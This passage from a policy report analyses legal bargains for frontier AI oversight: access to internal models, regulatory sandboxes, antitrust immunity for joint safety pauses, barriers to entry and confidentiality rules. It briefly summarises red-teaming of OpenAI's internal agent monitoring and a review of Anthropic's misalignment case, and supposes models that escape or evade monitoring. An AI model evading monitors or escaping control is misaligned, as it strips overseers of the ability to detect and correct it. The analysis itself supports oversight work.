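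Suppose the developer in the earlier valuation also faces a 1 per cent chance each year that an internal model escapes and leads to a $1 billion judgment against it. Immunity from that claim would save the developer an expected $10 million a year, while continuous access would cost it $210 million. The chance would have to reach 21 per cent for the expected saving to match that cost.

A legislature could instead offer protection for released products in return for access to internal systems. In the same example, that protection was worth $120 million, so the two together would save the company $130 million, which is still too little. Immunity from state enforcement might be worth more, but it would also end investigations like California's.

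Without private claims, lawsuits also do little to make a company careful with its internal models, so access to those models matters more than access to released products. Companies have little reason to offer that access in a trade, which is a good argument for making it compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would.

### What outsiders have seen without a law

Two reports that METR published in October 2026 provide a useful benchmark for what a bill should secure. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* describes a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents working inside the company, as it stood in July. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had three weeks of deep access. They found several gaps, including some training that OpenAI wasn't monitoring when they began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

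METR's other report reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour the company did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

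A quarterly summary under SB 53 probably wouldn't have revealed either problem unless the company already knew about it and chose to include it. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act could demand similar access by right, and the government would get the IVO's findings. Anthropic's June framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, would require developers to give evaluators unredacted risk reports, access to their most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. Those terms would support a review like METR's review of Anthropic, but they don't clearly entitle evaluators to attack a company's monitoring systems, as the researchers did at OpenAI.

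Neither company received statutory relief in return, which is good evidence that developers will sometimes give deep access without it. But both took part voluntarily, and METR had no power to order changes. A legislature should therefore treat this access as a minimum, and add the right to return and the power to restrict a model that the company cannot monitor.

### The bills against the four questions

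The table applies the four questions from the start to a model used only inside the company.

| Bill | What may the overseer see? | When may it look? | What can it do about what it finds? | Does the company lose relief if it refuses or deceives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Whatever the certifier's plan covers and the developer accepts | As the certifier's plan provides | Refuse a certificate | Only if it loses the certificate |
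| SB 813, signed | Whatever the developer agrees to show | When the developer hires an assessor | Advise the developer | There is almost no relief to lose |
| RISE Act | Nothing, as there is no overseer | Never | Nothing | The immunity doesn't cover internal use |
| SB 53 | Summaries written by the company | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Seek fines for broken duties, but not stop the model | There is no relief to lose |
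| FRONTIER Act, July | Records, staff and systems at very large developers; less at others | At least every six months at very large developers, and whenever the Under Secretary requires | Suspend internal use if catastrophe is imminent | No; it faces fines but keeps preemption |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | The model and the company's work, through government evaluators on site | Before internal use and before release | Issue emergency orders and limit the growth of capabilities | There is no preemption of stronger state laws to lose |

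## Regulatory sandboxes: waived rules for shared data

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product while a regulator suspends named rules or reduces the penalties for breaking them. The test runs for a fixed time, often with a limited number of users, and the company reports the results. Since December 2025, for example, Utah has let an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions (Deseret News, 2026). The company can offer a service that licensing rules would otherwise obstruct, and the state learns how well it works. This is closer to a real trade than the federal bills, because a company has to apply for the relief and can decline it.

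### Four sets of terms

Utah, Texas and the European Union have put AI sandboxes into law. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a federal one in September 2025.

| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gets | Waived state rules, time to fix violations, or lower fines | Waived licences and other state rules | Waived federal agency rules and guidance | No fines under the act, though its rules still apply |
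| Longest period | 12 months, plus two 12-month extensions | 36 months, plus extensions for good cause | Two years, plus four two-year renewals | A limited time set in each plan |
| Data owed | Reports set by the agreement; regular state audits | Quarterly reports on performance, risks and user feedback | Periodic reports; notice of harm within 72 hours; records on request | Whatever the plan requires; the authority writes an exit report |
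| Who may end it | The state's AI policy office, at any time and for any reason | The department running the programme, on an agency's recommendation | The White House science office, after 30 days to correct a breach | The national authority, if nothing reduces a significant risk |
| Can injured people sue? | The statute doesn't bar it | The statute doesn't bar it | Yes, consumers expressly | Yes, expressly |

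Utah supervises its participants the most closely. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires the state's AI policy office to audit them regularly. The office can waive a rule only if the head of the agency responsible for it also agrees, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) made the relief more generous. An agreement can now expressly permit a company to use AI despite a law that might impede that use, and can run for three years instead of two. Legislators also removed the office's duty to set benchmarks with participants and assess the outcomes, although the office must still report its findings to the legislature every year.

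The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) stops the attorney general and state agencies from punishing a participant for breaking a waived rule during the test. One part of the state's AI law cannot be waived. The statute does not require audits or prompt notice of accidents. If a quarterly report were due on 31 March, a company whose system hurt someone on 2 January could wait until then to report the injury, unless the state had asked for more information.

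Cruz's bill, the *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), has stronger reporting duties. Participants would have to keep records and hand them over on request, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would tell Congress each year which companies had waivers and what harm the public had suffered. But the bill would make waivers easy to get and keep. An agency would have 90 days to decide on a request, extendable once by 30 days, and OSTP would treat a failure to respond as consent. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP, which, as Lawfare points out, would have the final say. OSTP would also have to renew a waiver, for up to ten years in total, unless circumstances had changed or the company was breaking its terms.

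Every year, OSTP would recommend that Congress amend or repeal rules that companies had operated safely without, and Congress would consider the recommendations under an accelerated procedure. The bill has no matching procedure for creating a new rule when a test goes badly. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, according to AGORA's *SANDBOX Act* (2025).

The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* offers much less relief. A company agrees on a plan with a national authority, and it avoids fines if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Regulators must also take the authority's exit report "positively into account" when they assess the product, which could speed up approval. Even the European Commission can read the exit report only if the company agrees.

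Each EU country must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The EU postponed the deadline by a year in July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). In August 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox and 16 countries had communicated no plans, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Ahern's *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists attracting companies among the main challenges, along with building capacity and coordinating the authorities. Companies may prefer not to show a regulator their problems if they mostly get advice in return.

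Maria Reyes, the injured warehouse worker, could probably still sue under all four designs. The SANDBOX Act waives only federal agency rules, and her claim rests on state law, so she would not need the bill's clause preserving the claims of consumers, which she was not. But a waiver could weaken some claims. In many states, a plaintiff can prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety rule meant to protect people like her, and a company with a waiver may not have broken it.

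### A chatbot in Utah's schools

Utah signed its first agreement on 2 December 2024 with ElizaChat, which was developing an app that schools could offer teenagers for talking about relationships, emotions and goals. A conversation about a pupil's distress can turn into therapy, and Utah requires therapists to have a licence.

Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes an agreement that gave the company 30 days to correct the problem if its app accidentally strayed into therapy. In return, ElizaChat had to protect pupils' data and refer severe cases to trusted adults. It also remained subject to consumer-protection law, according to TechBuzz News (2024). The state authorised a phased rollout in participating school districts. Before the signing, Zach Boyd, the office's director, had expected the company to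 start with a small group of pupils and expand as it met safety standards, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*.

The relief is narrow because the licensing rule stays in force and the company gets only time to comply. ElizaChat shares data with the state and talks with it about safety and compliance, according to Government Technology. Boyd said the office had learned a lot in its first year, but that doesn't show what it learned from this pilot.

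A new law followed in late March 2025, when Utah's governor signed a bill on mental-health chatbots (Gluck, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025). The Utah Legislature's *AI Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires these chatbots to make disclosures to users and restricts what they may do with personal information. It also creates rebuttable presumptions for suppliers that meet its policy requirements. Utah had earlier made a temporary bargain with one company, and the law offers a permanent one to all suppliers.

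The governor signed the bill less than four months after the ElizaChat agreement, so results from the pilot can hardly have shaped it. The office's consultations are a better explanation. It began talking to health providers, mental-health companies and start-ups soon after it opened in 2024, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*. The episode is decent evidence that an office in regular contact with companies can help a state legislate quickly, but it only weakly supports the idea that waiving rules produced the knowledge behind the bill.

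### What financial sandboxes achieved

Sandboxes began in finance, so the best measurements of their effects come from there. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first one in 2015. Firms test new products on a limited number of customers for six months, and a case officer guides them through the rules.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the FCA's first five groups of entrants, 118 firms admitted between November 2016 and April 2019. It compared firms that had already joined with firms that would join later, and entrants with firms of similar age, industry and location that never joined. On both comparisons, entrants raised about 15 per cent more capital, or roughly $700,000. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found that entrants were more likely to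 survive and obtained more patents.

The gains were largest for small, young firms, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. This suggests that firms benefited both from the regulator's advice and from being selected, which reassured investors.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found a less favourable result for the firms themselves. Sandbox firms did better than similar outsiders, but no better after taking part than before, so the FCA may have attracted or chosen stronger firms. The fundraising comparison covered only 38 sandbox firms and 38 others and could have missed a moderate gain. The paper also found that more start-ups entered an industry, and raised more money, after one of its firms joined the sandbox.

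None of this shows that sandboxes make products safer. Cornelli and colleagues say too little time had passed to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. A firm that raises more money and survives longer might also harm more customers. To measure safety, researchers would need to compare complaints or losses per customer for products inside and outside the sandbox.

### Whether the data justifies the waiver

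Critics object that a waiver removes a protection immediately, while the state may learn little in return. SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill* lists the danger that looser rules will allow risky testing with little oversight.

Small tests can also easily miss rare harms. Suppose 500 pupils try a chatbot that seriously harms one user in 10,000. The test has a 95 per cent chance of producing no serious harm. The state would need to observe about 30,000 users without a serious harm to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000, and a test that large would expose many more people to the chatbot under relaxed rules. A small test can still reveal common faults, such as an app often failing to alert an adult.

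Regulators also need staff to check what companies tell them. Utah's AI policy office had four staff members, according to a summary from the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. An office that small would struggle to audit several companies closely.

The Doctronic pilot led to a dispute over expertise. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board sent the state a letter of concern, and officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The law requires an agency head's consent but not a licensing board's. The AI policy office and the licensing division that joined the agreement are both part of the Department of Commerce, so the division's signature is a weaker check than it first appears.

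Cruz replies that a sandbox gives companies room to build inside "a defined space bounded by guardrails for safety and accountability", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. His bill requires companies to warn consumers that a product is experimental and preserves consumers' right to sue for actual damages. Supporters can also fairly argue that some rules written for human professionals do little good for software, and a supervised test is a sensible way to find out which.

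That argument works well for a waiver as narrow as ElizaChat's. It is less convincing for the SANDBOX Act, under which an overworked agency could lose a safety rule by missing a deadline. Cruz also cites the financial sandboxes of more than 50 countries in the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, but the British studies support a claim about investment, not public protection.

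### What a sandbox offers a frontier developer

No frontier developer had signed an agreement with Utah by January 2026. National Law Review names ElizaChat, Doctronic and Dentacor, whose product helps diagnose dental conditions. There is no clear evidence that a frontier developer has since joined a sandbox in Utah or anywhere else.

Such companies have little reason to apply. They need no federal licence that a sandbox could waive, and the largest don't need a regulator's approval to attract investors. A start-up that built a health app on a frontier developer's model might apply, but the start-up would then be the participant and would owe data about its app.

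The data owed generally concerns whatever the company is testing:

- Utah audits a participant's use of the technology covered by the agreement.
- Texas allows research and training before deployment, but the reports cover only the system under test.
- The SANDBOX Act extends to production methods that use AI, which might include a developer's internal coding agents. OSTP could inspect only records directly related to the company's participation.
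- The EU's plans cover individual AI systems before companies sell them or put them into service.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lets the EU's AI Office open a sandbox for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A frontier developer's chatbot could qualify, though smaller companies would have priority. The office would supervise the chatbot but would gain no general right to examine the developer's other unreleased models.

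The SANDBOX Act could even reduce access to frontier developers if Congress passed it alongside the FRONTIER Act. OSTP could waive agency rules even where a statute requires the agency to make them, and the FRONTIER Act leaves details such as minimum requirements for IVOs to regulations. A developer could ask for a waiver of those regulations and appeal to OSTP if the Commerce Department refused. It would still have to hire an IVO, because the statute requires it, but the IVO might no longer have to meet the same standards. Congress could prevent this by excluding rules on AI safety oversight from the sandbox.

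## Antitrust immunity for joint safety measures, and the effect on smaller rivals

Antitrust law protects competition between companies, and it can make even a well-meant safety agreement between AI developers illegal. Some developers have therefore sought an exemption. An exemption would not affect Maria Reyes's injury claim, but it could harm customers, who might pay more or wait longer for better models, and smaller rivals that an agreement might shut out.

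### What rivals may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so a good motive or a good result is no defence. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause by AI companies looks much like an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing on when not to develop and sell products.

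Suppose three AI developers find that their newest models can evade monitoring, and agree to stop training larger ones for six months. During the pause, customers can't buy anything better, and the companies have less reason to cut prices. If customers proved they had overpaid by $100 million, a court would triple the damages to $300 million and could make any one of the companies pay the full amount. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal enforcers approved of the pause.

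Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market, but a cautious company lawyer wouldn't rely on that.

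Other joint safety work is much less risky.

| Conduct | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One developer delays a release on its own | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Rivals jointly ask Congress to require a pause | Generally lawful, because companies may petition the government together |
| Rivals test each other's models or share safety findings | Rule of reason; usually defensible if they don't discuss prices or release plans |
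| Rivals agree to refuse a dangerous practice, such as letting agents train models unmonitored | Probably rule of reason; riskier if it limits output or excludes a competitor |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test would stop the others' work |
| Rivals agree to delay releases or pause training | Possibly illegal per se |

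OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why they didn't include unreleased models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. It requires courts to judge such research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it doesn't protect agreements to restrict output.

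Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of testing and sharing findings. Those routes help less with an agreement to pause development, because a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop customers or states from suing.

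### Immunity in return for state supervision

Antitrust law already contains a bargain in which companies get immunity only if a state supervises them. It began with *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a Supreme Court case about a California programme that kept raisin prices up by letting growers sell only 30 per cent of their standard crop freely. The growers had voted for the programme, but a state commission approved it and the state enforced it. The Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states themselves. It added that a state can't give companies immunity simply by authorising them to break the act.

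The Court turned this into a two-part test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must have clearly expressed a policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise what the private companies do. California required wine producers to set resale prices and punished wholesalers that undercut them. This met the first requirement, but the scheme failed the second because no official checked whether the prices were reasonable.

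*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) extended the supervision requirement to some state agencies. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters telling people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth, which they did at lower prices than dentists. The Court denied the board immunity by six votes to three, because people active in the market controlled it and nobody supervised them. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that the board was immune because it was a state agency.

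The majority set out what active supervision requires. The supervisor must:

- review the substance of a decision, and not merely the procedure behind it
- have the power to veto or change the decision
- make a real decision, since the mere possibility of review doesn't count
- have no active business in the market

### Three developers pause training

If California passed a law encouraging developers to agree on pauses when their models became dangerous, the law could satisfy the first part of the *Midcal* test. Immunity for the six-month pause by Alder, Birch and Cedar would then depend on what state officials did.

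If the companies only had to file their agreement with an agency, they would have no immunity. The result would probably be the same if the agreement took effect automatically after 30 days without an objection and nobody at the agency had studied it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar arrangement for title insurance rates in *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992). A five-member board with three members from the developers would need its own supervisor, as did the dentist-controlled board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015).

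A stronger scheme would give the decision to an official with no ties to the industry. She reads the test results, questions the engineers and hears from customers and smaller rivals. She shortens the pause to four months, which she decides is enough, and reviews it every month. This would very likely count as active supervision.

The state official supervising the pause would need the companies' internal test results to judge whether the danger justified it, and would need to see how their repairs were going to judge whether it was still necessary. The companies would have state-action immunity only if this supervision actually happened, whereas under the July text of the FRONTIER Act developers would keep preemption even if oversight failed. But the official's access would extend only to matters relevant to the pause, and few states employ anyone who could evaluate a frontier training run.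 The immunity also covers only federal antitrust law, so Texas or a foreign government could still sue under its own antitrust law.

### Immunity from Congress

Congress wrote the Sherman Act, so it can make exceptions without requiring any supervision. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies' exchanges of cyber threat information for security purposes from antitrust law, and no official has to approve each exchange. This is sensible for a warning about an attack, which has little to do with prices, but a pause directly limits what customers can buy.

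Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is a better model for a pause. It lets companies make voluntary agreements, organised by the government, to meet national defence needs. The US Attorney General must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. A company that is later sued can use the agreement as a defence if it proves that it followed the terms. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

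Informal government encouragement does not confer antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that federal officials' knowledge or tacit approval of the oil companies' scheme would not have given the companies immunity. A White House request that AI developers slow down would therefore give them little protection unless a statute backed it.

Felstead proposes letting the joint-research law cover output limits tied to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review. But he considers a compulsory pause the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to pause whenever a model crossed a set level of danger, they would be obeying the law, so they would hardly need an antitrust exemption.

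### The 2026 request for a waiver

Anthropic first urged regulators to give guidance on which joint safety work existing law allowed, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which quotes the company. The antitrust agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and now its chairman, voted against withdrawing them. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new ones.

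In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. It said that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had already secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

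OpenAI has said that it needs no antitrust waiver. That is plausible for sharing test results or incident reports, but less so for a binding pause agreed with its competitors.

Ferguson responded on 15 September at Georgetown University, giving what he called his personal opinion. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Ferguson did not name Anthropic but objected to companies seeking an exemption and new regulation together, saying they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley rejected an exemption the same day (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*). Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates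 Risk*).

Critics outside government were also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One pointed to a long history of companies using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their answers are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

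Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes speed limits and pacing among five principles for a federal law. It also reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic agreed to this without an exemption, but competitors that have made no such commitment might bargain harder.

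### How oversight can keep rivals out

Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry applies to most of the bargains proposed for AI, partly because some compliance costs are the same for every company. A $600,000 first-level audit would take 12 per cent of the annual revenue of a start-up earning $5 million, but 0.006 per cent of that of a large developer earning $10 billion.

Compliance also takes up a larger share of expenses at smaller banks. *Scale Matters* (2016), by Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Clark Neely, used a survey of American community banks. Compliance made up 8.7 per cent of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, compared with 2.9 per cent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion.

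It is harder to show that such costs keep new companies out. Investors founded more than 100 American banks a year before the 2008 financial crisis and fewer than two a year from 2009 to 2013, while regulation became stricter. But *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), by Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimated that at least 75 per cent of the decline would have happened without the stricter regulation, largely because of low interest rates and a weak economy.

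Europe's data-protection law offers more direct evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, studied websites' outside technology suppliers. A week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration had risen 17 per cent because websites mostly dropped small suppliers. The number of suppliers had recovered by the end of that year. The law applied to companies of nearly every size, so it is more comparable to an AI law without size thresholds than to one with them.

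Relief can also widen the gap between large and small developers. If a start-up couldn't afford the certificate in the March 2025 version of SB 813, it would face lawsuits that a certified competitor could defeat. Business customers might then prefer the competitor even if both models were equally safe. A size threshold doesn't solve this problem if developers below it can't get the relief. For example, the Illinois liability shield that OpenAI supported would protect only frontier developers.

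Established companies can also shape the standards that their rivals must meet. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a private fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model code, which many states adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the steel group's conduct was not immune from antitrust law. Leading AI developers could similarly use safety standards to keep out rivals if their employees dominated the bodies that write safety tests.

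A limit on the pace of progress could preserve the leaders' advantage even without any compliance costs. Smaller companies could catch up if it bound only Alder, Birch and Cedar, but if it bound everyone at the frontier, the order of the companies might hardly change while it lasted. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. In his September essay, Amodei says one attraction of coordinated pacing is that developers would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". The leading companies' interest in a limit doesn't make the danger less real, but it is a good reason to let somebody else set the limit.

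### Whether size thresholds protect small companies

Supporters of frontier AI laws reply that these laws exempt small companies. Amodei, defending a state law that applies only to the largest developers, adds that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. His argument is convincing for start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but less so for those that train competing models, since Anthropic would gain if they failed.

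The tiers in the July text of the FRONTIER Act deal well with the objection about fixed costs. A company that just reaches the spending threshold for an annual audit spends about $333 million a year on AI, so a $600,000 audit would add less than 0.2 per cent to that spending. In the top tier, average spending is at least $3.3 billion a year, so a $5 million assessment would add at most about 0.15 per cent. Companies too small for these tiers would still benefit from the preemption of state law, without paying for an audit.

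The computing threshold keeps most small companies out of even the lowest tier. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. A company with that much to spend could also afford to write a report on its model.

Delay is a more serious barrier. In August, Fortune quoted David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, predicting that a regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval. An established developer can keep selling its old model during a two-month wait, but a start-up whose only product is under review has nothing to sell. The July text largely avoids this problem because it doesn't require approval before release. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would let the government block releases, so their sponsors should consider setting deadlines for reviewers and providing enough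 staff to meet them.

### Open-weight developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the models. Start-ups can use these open-weight models instead of buying access from the largest companies, so rules that discouraged developers from publishing weights could strengthen those companies considerably.

The July text has no general exemption for open-weight models. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, releasing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An IVO might find it harder to approve such a release, because users can remove the safeguards. An emergency order would also work badly, since the developer can stop distributing the model but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The bill makes one accommodation, which is that developers have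 to secure only weights that are not public.

The bill might also cover companies that only adapt an open-weight model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and spends $20,000 adapting it to read medical records. Because the bill counts the original training run, a regulator could conclude that the start-up had trained a frontier model and had to file the lowest tier's reports. Congress could avoid this by counting only the computing that the company itself used or paid for.

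Another clause could disadvantage later entrants. The bill excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI foundation model. A new open-weight developer therefore couldn't claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's downloadable model already gave attackers the same help.

Some of this extra burden is justified, because a developer can withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. But the assessor should consider how much danger a release adds beyond that of models already available. Otherwise, the bill could block a new competitor's model while an equally dangerous one remains available.

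## Secrecy guarantees offered for access

Continuous access cost the hypothetical developer $210 million a year, including $130 million from leaks and damaging findings. A promise of secrecy could therefore make access much cheaper for a company without giving it any immunity. But "confidential" can mean preventing leaks or hiding findings, which are very different.

### What a developer fears

Suppose an inspector has written a report on the developer that Maria Reyes, the injured warehouse worker, is suing. The report describes how the company's monitoring system works and warns that nobody has tested the safeguards against attacks on industrial controls.

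A newspaper could request the government's copy of a company's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records, or under a state equivalent. An exemption from those laws would block such requests, but it wouldn't stop an inspector from taking the company's secrets to a competitor. Preventing leaks requires secure storage, limits on where inspectors may work next, and penalties. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority already commit a crime, but Congress would have to decide whether to extend that rule to private assessors.

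None of this would keep the report from Reyes, who can demand the company's own copy in discovery. A judge can order her lawyers to keep the monitoring details secret and still let them use the warning at trial. To stop her from using the report at all, the company would need a statute making it privileged or inadmissible. Such a statute would be much like a liability shield, because it could decide her case.

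The company also has to protect its conversations with its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege lets it withhold an engineer's request for legal advice about the safeguards, though not the underlying test results. In most federal courts, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from anyone else. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied that rule in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) even though prosecutors had promised confidentiality.

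### Protections in existing law

| Protection | Does it keep material from the press? | Does it keep material out of court? | Does the company keep its legal privilege? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA's exemption for commercial secrets | Usually | No | Usually not |
| Bank-examination rules | Almost always | Partly | Yes, by statute |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Yes | The submitted copy, if the company acted in good faith | Yes, by statute |
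| Protections for voluntary aviation safety data | Usually | Courts disagree | The statutes don't settle it |

An early dispute over commercial secrets concerned nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that inspects plants, voluntarily gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that they stay private, and a campaign group requested them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court adopted a rule that protects voluntary submissions if the provider doesn't customarily release such information, partly because companies might otherwise stop sharing.

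Courts generally used to ask whether releasing information that the government had compelled a company to provide would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amounts individual shops received from the federal food-stamp programme. The Court held, by six votes to three, that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would also have required proof that release would cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

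Most of a developer's unpublished test results would probably meet the *Argus Leader* standard. An account of an embarrassing accident might too, since companies can also keep accidents private. But a 2016 amendment to FOIA also requires agencies to foresee some harm from release before withholding a record, and judges disagree about what counts as harm to a commercial secret.

Banks have firmer protection. FOIA exempts nearly everything related to an examination report. A separate privilege, held by the regulator, protects examiners' opinions in court, though it doesn't generally cover plain facts and a judge can override it for good cause. Since 2006, a statute has also let banks give privileged documents to their regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else.

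The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 gives stronger protection to companies that voluntarily tell the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in important systems. Neither a plaintiff nor the government may directly use the submission in a civil suit without the company's consent. An official who knowingly leaks it faces up to a year in prison. Reyes could still demand the original logs from the company, because the act doesn't protect information that people obtain independently.

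The 2002 act covers only voluntary submissions, so it would not protect reports that an AI law required. Extending it to required reports would have a serious drawback, because a state attorney general could not then use a developer's own report to prove that the developer had broken the law.

Federal statutes restrict what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may release from the safety data that airlines volunteer, but crash victims who sue can still seek that data from the airline. After a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court gave pilots' safety reports a limited privilege from disclosure. Another court refused to recognize that privilege in a case over a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky.

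### What California's laws keep secret

Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, incident reports, companies' summaries of internal-use risks, and reports from employees are exempt from the state's public-records act. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), officials may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

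From January 2027, the state must also produce an annual report on incidents, using aggregated, anonymized information. Because there are so few frontier developers, a detailed report might still identify the company involved, which gives officials a reason to leave out most of the detail.

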